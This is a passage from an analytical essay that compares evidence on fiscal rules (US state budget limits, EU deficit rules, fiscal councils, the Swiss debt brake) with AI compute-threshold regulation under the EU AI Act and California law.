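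Inman found that states did not postpone other obligations or save less in pension and insurance funds to meet the limits. He suggests that they couldn't, because those funds usually had their own balance rules. The studies described earlier, in which borrowing moved to public authorities and local governments, mostly concerned limits on debt. Bohn and Inman instead studied limits on the fund that pays for everyday services. A state could well obey a limit on that fund while evading a limit on debt.

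States can get around even the everyday fund's balance requirement by paying for current services out of "special funds" that don't have to balance every year. A Tax Notes summary of a report for Congress describes this as common but gives no amounts.

A more basic problem is that states choose their own rules, so strict rules may simply reflect voters who dislike deficits and would have elected thrifty governments anyway (Poterba 1996). Poterba's partial answer is that many limits entered state constitutions by historical accident and have been hard to remove, so they are weak evidence of what today's voters want. His *Do Budget Rules Work?* (1996) concluded that fiscal institutions matter, but that the evidence was too coarse for detailed advice on designing them.

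### Open budgets

Alt and colleagues tested Milesi-Ferretti's prediction that fiscal rules produce more accounting tricks where budgets are opaque. They used data on 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007 and gave each country a transparency score between 0 and 1, based on how much budget information its government published. They then estimated how much the Stability and Growth Pact changed the stock-flow adjustment, the part of debt growth that the deficit doesn't explain:

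effect of the Pact, in points of GDP = 10.54 − 12.85 × transparency

| Country | Transparency score | Predicted effect of the Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.50 | +4.1 |
| Italy | 0.58 | +3.1 |
| Germany | 0.68 | +1.8 |
| Sweden | 0.83 | −0.1 |
| France and the United Kingdom | 0.87 | −0.6 |

These figures are estimates from a fitted line, not measurements of each country, and the margin of error is wide. At Greece's level of transparency, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to eight points. At the other end of the scale, the effect is indistinguishable from zero.

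In the least transparent countries, the adjustment also rose by about one point with each year closer to an election, and by 1.6 points for each 1% by which output fell below trend. Neither elections nor recessions raised it in the most transparent countries.

The result holds without Greece, and also without Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden, which ran large surpluses after the Pact began. But the Pact began in the same year for every country, so only the comparison between open and opaque governments can separate its effect from anything else that changed in 1998. Many of the transparency scores date from the end of the period or later, so Alt and colleagues had to assume that transparency hadn't changed since 1990.

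If opaque governments were only hiding their deficits, their debts should also have kept growing while debt growth slowed under open governments. Alt and colleagues estimated that the Pact lowered yearly debt growth by 3.1 points in the most opaque countries and 4.0 in the most open. The standard error on each figure is nearly four points, so the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the effect differed between the two groups.

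Alves and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Seiferling that found no correlation between transparency and carefully measured adjustments. This conflicts less with Alt and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the more transparent governments in their data also had slightly larger adjustments on average, 0.9% of GDP against 0.7%. Transparency affected only how governments reacted to the Pact, elections and recessions, which a simple correlation would miss.

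### Fiscal councils

A fiscal council is a public body, independent of the government, that assesses budgets and often publishes its own forecasts. Maltritz (2024), in *Fiscal Councils and Creative Accounting in EU Member States*, studied 27 EU countries and found that councils alone had no significant effect on stock-flow adjustments, but that they did reduce the creative accounting prompted by fiscal rules.

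Suppose a deficit rule raises the adjustment by 2 points of GDP in a country without a council and by 0.5 points in a country with one, and both countries have the same adjustment when no rule applies. The council then reduces the adjustment by 1.5 points, but only when a rule applies. This makes sense if councils work by embarrassing governments, because a government without a limit to meet has less to hide.

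The evidence for fiscal councils is thinner than for American courts. It relies on the stock-flow adjustment, which has the measurement problems described earlier. Many EU countries set up councils after the debt crisis of 2010, when Eurostat was gaining its audit powers, so Eurostat may deserve some of the credit. Most councils can only criticise, unlike Chile's expert panels, whose estimates the government has to use.

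### The Swiss debt brake

Swiss voters approved a "debt brake" for the federal budget in 2001, and it took effect in 2003. It caps spending at the revenue the government would collect if the economy were producing its normal output:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (normal output ÷ actual output)

If the government expects 80 billion Swiss francs in revenue and output is 1% below normal, it may spend about 80.8 billion francs. In a boom, it has to spend less than it collects.

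Unlike the EU's 3% limit, the Swiss rule keeps a running record of past breaches. A "compensation account" adds up the yearly differences between the actual balance and the one the rule allowed. If the account's deficit grows too large, the government must make up the shortfall within three years. A separate "amortisation account" records extraordinary spending, such as pandemic aid. Parliament may approve this spending above the ceiling, but later budgets must normally make up for it within six years.

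The 2024 figures from the Swiss Federal Finance Administration show how the accounts work:

| Item | CHF million |
|---|---|
| Deficit the rule allowed, because output was below normal | −504 |
| Actual balance on ordinary spending | +817 |
| Better than required | +1,321 |
| Extraordinary spending, net of extraordinary receipts | −897 |
| **Change in the amortisation account** | **+424** |

The accounts remove most of the gain from shifting dates. If the finance ministry persuaded taxpayers to pay CHF 500 million in December instead of January, this year's result would improve by that amount and next year's would worsen by the same amount, leaving the running balance unchanged. Under the EU's limit, the same shift can decide whether a country complies in a given year.

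Classing spending as extraordinary is the obvious way around the ceiling, but it only postpones the cost. In at least one case, the exemption also seems to have been temporary. The government classed CHF 470 million of spending on people who had fled Ukraine as extraordinary in its 2026 budget, but from 2027 the Finance Administration includes all such spending in the regular budget.

Researchers have estimated the effect of Switzerland's fiscal rule by comparing the country with a weighted mix of others chosen to resemble it before 2003. Using this method, Pfeil and Feld found that the rule improved the budget balance by an average of about 3.6 percentage points over five years. Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2018), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, found a significant reduction in debt. They attribute it to a precise target that allows for the economic cycle, a scope wide enough to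 prevent loopholes, and strict political enforcement, but warn that the rule might not work as well in countries with a different political culture.

Paetz, in *The Swiss debt brake after one decade*, reports that federal debt fell by about nine percentage points of GDP between 2003 and 2013. Poterba's objection is especially strong here, because Swiss voters approved the rule by a very large majority. A country that wants lower debt that much might have reduced it without a rule.

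Swiss cantons, the equivalent of states, also have debt brakes. Burret and Feld found that these rules reduced deficits most when the researchers' measure of the deficit closely matched the one the rule targeted, and they found no substantial evasion. But the cantons may have shifted some of the cost to municipalities. *Vertical Effects of Fiscal Rules* (Burret and Feld, 2014) examines how such rules affect other levels of government. In related work, Burret and Feld cite a survey of 133 municipal officials in the canton of Zurich, which adopted a debt brake in 2001. Most reported that the canton had shifted costs onto their municipalities between 1999 and 2009, but the survey can't show that the debt brake was the reason.

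Critics of the federal rule mostly complain that it is too tight. At the end of 2024 the compensation account had a credit of CHF 20 billion, so governments had spent far less than the rule allowed. Le News' *Swiss finance minister defends austerity despite surprise surplus in 2025* (2026) reports that revenue has often exceeded forecasts. The minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, replied that deviations from the budget had averaged only 0.1% over ten years, and that part of the 2025 revenue, from Geneva, was exceptional. Swiss finance ministers seem to make pessimistic forecasts, unlike euro governments with large deficits, whose forecasts were too optimistic.

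The pandemic put more strain on the rule. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Federal debt*, the amortisation account was still CHF 26.3 billion short at the end of 2025. Parliament allowed more than the usual six years to make up the shortfall, but the shortfall remained on record.

### The EU's spending path

In April 2024 the EU replaced several yearly targets with a single limit on spending. Each government now follows a path for net expenditure over four years, or up to seven. According to Alves and colleagues, the European Commission sets this path by working backwards from a projection of the country's debt. By the end of the plan, debt must be on a plausibly downward path, with at least a 70% chance of falling over the following five years. It must also fall by at least one point of GDP a year if it exceeds 90% of GDP, or half a point if it is between 60% and 90%.

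The limit covers spending that the government controls. It leaves out interest, EU-funded programmes and the extra unemployment benefits that a recession causes, and subtracts the revenue from new taxes. Suppose a government spent €200 billion last year and its path allows 3% growth. It may spend €206 billion this year, or €208 billion if it introduces a tax that raises €2 billion. If a recession cuts its revenue by €8 billion, its allowance doesn't change, so it has no reason to hide the resulting deficit.

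Two old weaknesses remain. The revenue from a new tax is an estimate, so a ministry that claims €3 billion instead of €2 billion can spend another €1 billion. And a subsidy that the ministry records as a share purchase doesn't count as expenditure.

The debt projection could in principle catch the second trick, but Alves and colleagues report that the Commission sets stock-flow adjustments to zero after the first two years for every country except Finland, Greece and Luxembourg. If a country's real adjustments were 1% of GDP a year, a ten-year projection would understate its debt by about eight percentage points of GDP. Alves and colleagues doubt the adjustments are that large for most countries.

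Like the Swiss rule, the EU's new system has a "control account" that adds up departures from each government's spending path. The first plans began only in 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the design works. That year, the EU let governments exceed their paths by up to 1.5% of GDP a year to spend more on defence, and more than half of them took up the offer. The exception may well be justified, but it also gives finance ministries a reason to label more spending as defence.

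Research on the earlier EU rules gives little evidence that spending limits work better than deficit limits. *Do Binding Fiscal Rules Enhance Fiscal Stability* (López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou, 2024) examined 27 countries from 1995 to 2022. Compliance with the 3% deficit rule was associated with better budget balances, but compliance with the other EU rules added nothing. A constitutional basis also added nothing, and neither did a high score for the strength of national rules, which takes independent monitoring into account.

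This seems to contradict Bohn and Inman, but the two studies measured different things. The 3% rule limits deficits, so complying with it is almost the same as having a good budget balance. López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou tried to correct for this by predicting each country's compliance from that of similar countries nearby. Only four countries in their data adopted constitutional limits during the period, and their measure of legal strength doesn't isolate who enforces the rule. They also examined recorded balances, which don't show how much governments hid.

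### The nearest provisions in AI law

The table matches each rule design with the closest provision for AI developers. The evidence ratings are judgements, and applying findings about governments to companies is an inference in every row.

| Design | Fiscal evidence | Nearest provision for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent enforcement | Moderate: 47 American states, but they chose their own rules | EU: Commission fines, with review by the Court of Justice. California: lawsuits by an elected Attorney General |
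| Transparency | Moderate: 14 EU countries, with wide margins of error | Published safety documents, which in California need not state training compute |
| Independent council | Weak to moderate: 27 EU countries, indirect measure | EU: a scientific panel that can alert the Commission. Illinois: yearly outside audits |
| Correction of past overruns | Moderate: one country with unusually thrifty voters | EU: duties apply from the date a model met the condition, even if the Commission learns later |
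| Broad total | Mixed: good results in Swiss cantons; the EU's spending path is too new | EU: nearly all compute that contributes to a model. American states: a narrower list |

California's Attorney General is about as independent of AI companies as an elected judge is of a state's budget, but has little evidence to work with. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The courts Bohn and Inman studied had a much easier task, since anyone could see whether a state had ended the year in deficit.

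Transparency seems to help fiscal rules because it exposes the figure that the rule limits. By that logic, California's transparency reports disclose the wrong thing, because they can omit the compute total that determines whether the law applies. A requirement to publish training compute would be closer to the open budgets that Alt and colleagues studied, though it would expose some trade secrets.

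Maltritz's result also suggests that auditors would achieve little without a binding rule to audit. Illinois has a binding rule, but its audits begin only once a developer has accepted that the rule covers it.

The EU's total is broad, but like any count of training compute, it leaves out inference. American states similarly borrowed through public authorities, whose debt the states' own accounts did not measure.

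### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk directly addresses this kind of gap. An annex to the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, scores on capability tests, autonomy and number of users. The scientific panel can also prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert.

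This power weakens the incentive to stop just short of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that trains a very capable model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure that it has escaped the duties, as it could under a fixed threshold alone.

California's law, unlike the EU's, doesn't let regulators designate models below its compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment gives DeepSeek's models as an example. A US government testing centre found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they fall below 10^26 operations, so California can't bring them under its law without changing the statute. Even the EU might struggle to designate them, because ease of hijacking isn't one of its listed criteria and the Commission would have to rely on their capabilities or reach.

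Developers can calculate a model's compute before training it, but they can't be sure whether the Commission will designate it afterwards. The criterion based on users could also lead the Commission to designate a popular model of modest ability. The power to designate deters evasion only if developers expect the Commission to use it, which requires staff who can find and test unreported models.

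### Changing the number

The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or member governments object. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises this as a quick way to keep up with the technology but notes that the procedure does not specify how an expert panel would choose a new figure.

Erben and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. But Ansari reports that the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, which is a reason to raise it.

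In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but its recommendations have no effect until legislators adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider input from academics, companies and the open-source community in its review, and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

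If the department recommended a lower threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passed it that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If efficiency doubled every nine months, the rate cited earlier, developers would by then need about 40% as much compute for the same ability, so a threshold that was right when recommended would already be too high.

The delay could spread to other places. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that state laws such as California's are inspiring a possible federal bill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any legal definition of frontier AI attached to audits must be able to change over time. It cites the early reliance on pre-training compute as an example of a measure that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have since become more important.

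However, experience with fiscal rules suggests that flexibility is risky. Inman lists being hard to amend among the conditions for an effective rule, and Chile's governments repeatedly loosened targets they were about to miss. If regulators can adjust a compute threshold, they can raise it when companies complain as well as lower it.

Legislators could reduce this risk by writing a formula into the law. A threshold of 10^26 that halved every nine months would fall to about 4 × 10^25 after one year and 1.6 × 10^25 after two. Developers could see the change coming, and nobody would have to argue for a new threshold each year. But the formula would be only as good as its assumed rate of progress, and progress has recently come in jumps.

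### Rules and standards

*Redesigning EU fiscal rules* (Blanchard, Leandro and Zettelmeyer, 2020) argues that no formula can adequately govern public finances and proposes replacing numeric limits with standards. A rule sets in advance what is allowed, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a standard forbids driving at an excessive speed and leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive.

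Their argument starts from the most debt a country can sustain. Let s be the largest primary surplus (the budget balance without interest) that the government can maintain, r the interest rate on its debt and g the growth rate of its economy. If r is greater than g, the highest sustainable debt, as a share of GDP, is:

b = s × (1 + g) / (r − g)

Suppose a government can manage a primary surplus of 3% of GDP. The limit then depends heavily on the gap between interest and growth:

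| (r − g) / (1 + g) | Highest sustainable debt, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| 3% | 100 |
| 2% | 150 |
| 1% | 300 |

When growth exceeds the interest rate, the formula gives no upper limit on debt, though Blanchard and colleagues warn that the gap can reverse. The EU's limit is 60% of GDP in every case. Nobody can predict growth, interest rates, or how much surplus voters will tolerate, so a rule strict enough to be safe everywhere would block sensible borrowing most of the time, while a looser rule would let some countries reach dangerous levels of debt. The EU tried to solve this by adding exceptions. Blanchard and colleagues compare the result to the Cathedral of Seville, where the original structure is hard to make out among the additions.

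One proposal would require governments to keep debt "sustainable with high probability". The Commission would simulate many possible futures for each country. A country would pass if, for example, there was at most a 5% chance that stabilising its debt would require a larger primary surplus than it was running.

New Zealand uses fiscal standards, such as keeping public debt at "prudent" levels. Each year the government must explain how its plans meet the standards, and parliament and the public judge the explanation. Blanchard and colleagues regard this as a success but don't think the EU could copy it, because a national parliament has little reason to worry about harm to other countries.

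Blanchard and colleagues therefore want an independent body to judge disputes, preferably the EU's Court of Justice or a special chamber of it. The present treaty keeps the Court out of most deficit cases. The treaty's negotiators combined strict numerical limits with lenient, political enforcement, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that flexible standards with the same enforcement might not constrain governments at all.

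The company safety frameworks that California requires come uncomfortably close to that combination. The statute defines the catastrophic risks that a framework must address, but each large developer decides how to assess them and what counts as adequate protection. The law then requires the developer to follow its own framework. New Zealand's system relies on scrutiny from voters, who are harmed by bad fiscal policy. A developer's shareholders and customers would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model, so their scrutiny is a weaker substitute for that of voters.

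The AI Act combines a standard, whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", with a numerical rule. Models above the 10^25 threshold are presumed to have these capabilities, but a provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Act's enforcement system suits a standard better than fiscal policy's does, because providers can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice.

Wider discretion would still have drawbacks. A small developer can check whether it has used 10^25 operations far more easily than it can prove that its model isn't dangerous. Officials would face lobbying over each decision, and they would have to rely on capability tests whose results depend on how much effort went into the testing. California's preference for simple definitions supports a rule for similar reasons.

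Court enforcement is also slow. Blanchard and colleagues concede that ordinary EU court cases take too long for budgets and want decisions within months, but a developer can release a successor to the disputed model in that time. A standard for AI would therefore need provisional duties that apply while the case is pending, much as Blanchard and colleagues propose that a government repeat the previous year's budget until the court rules.
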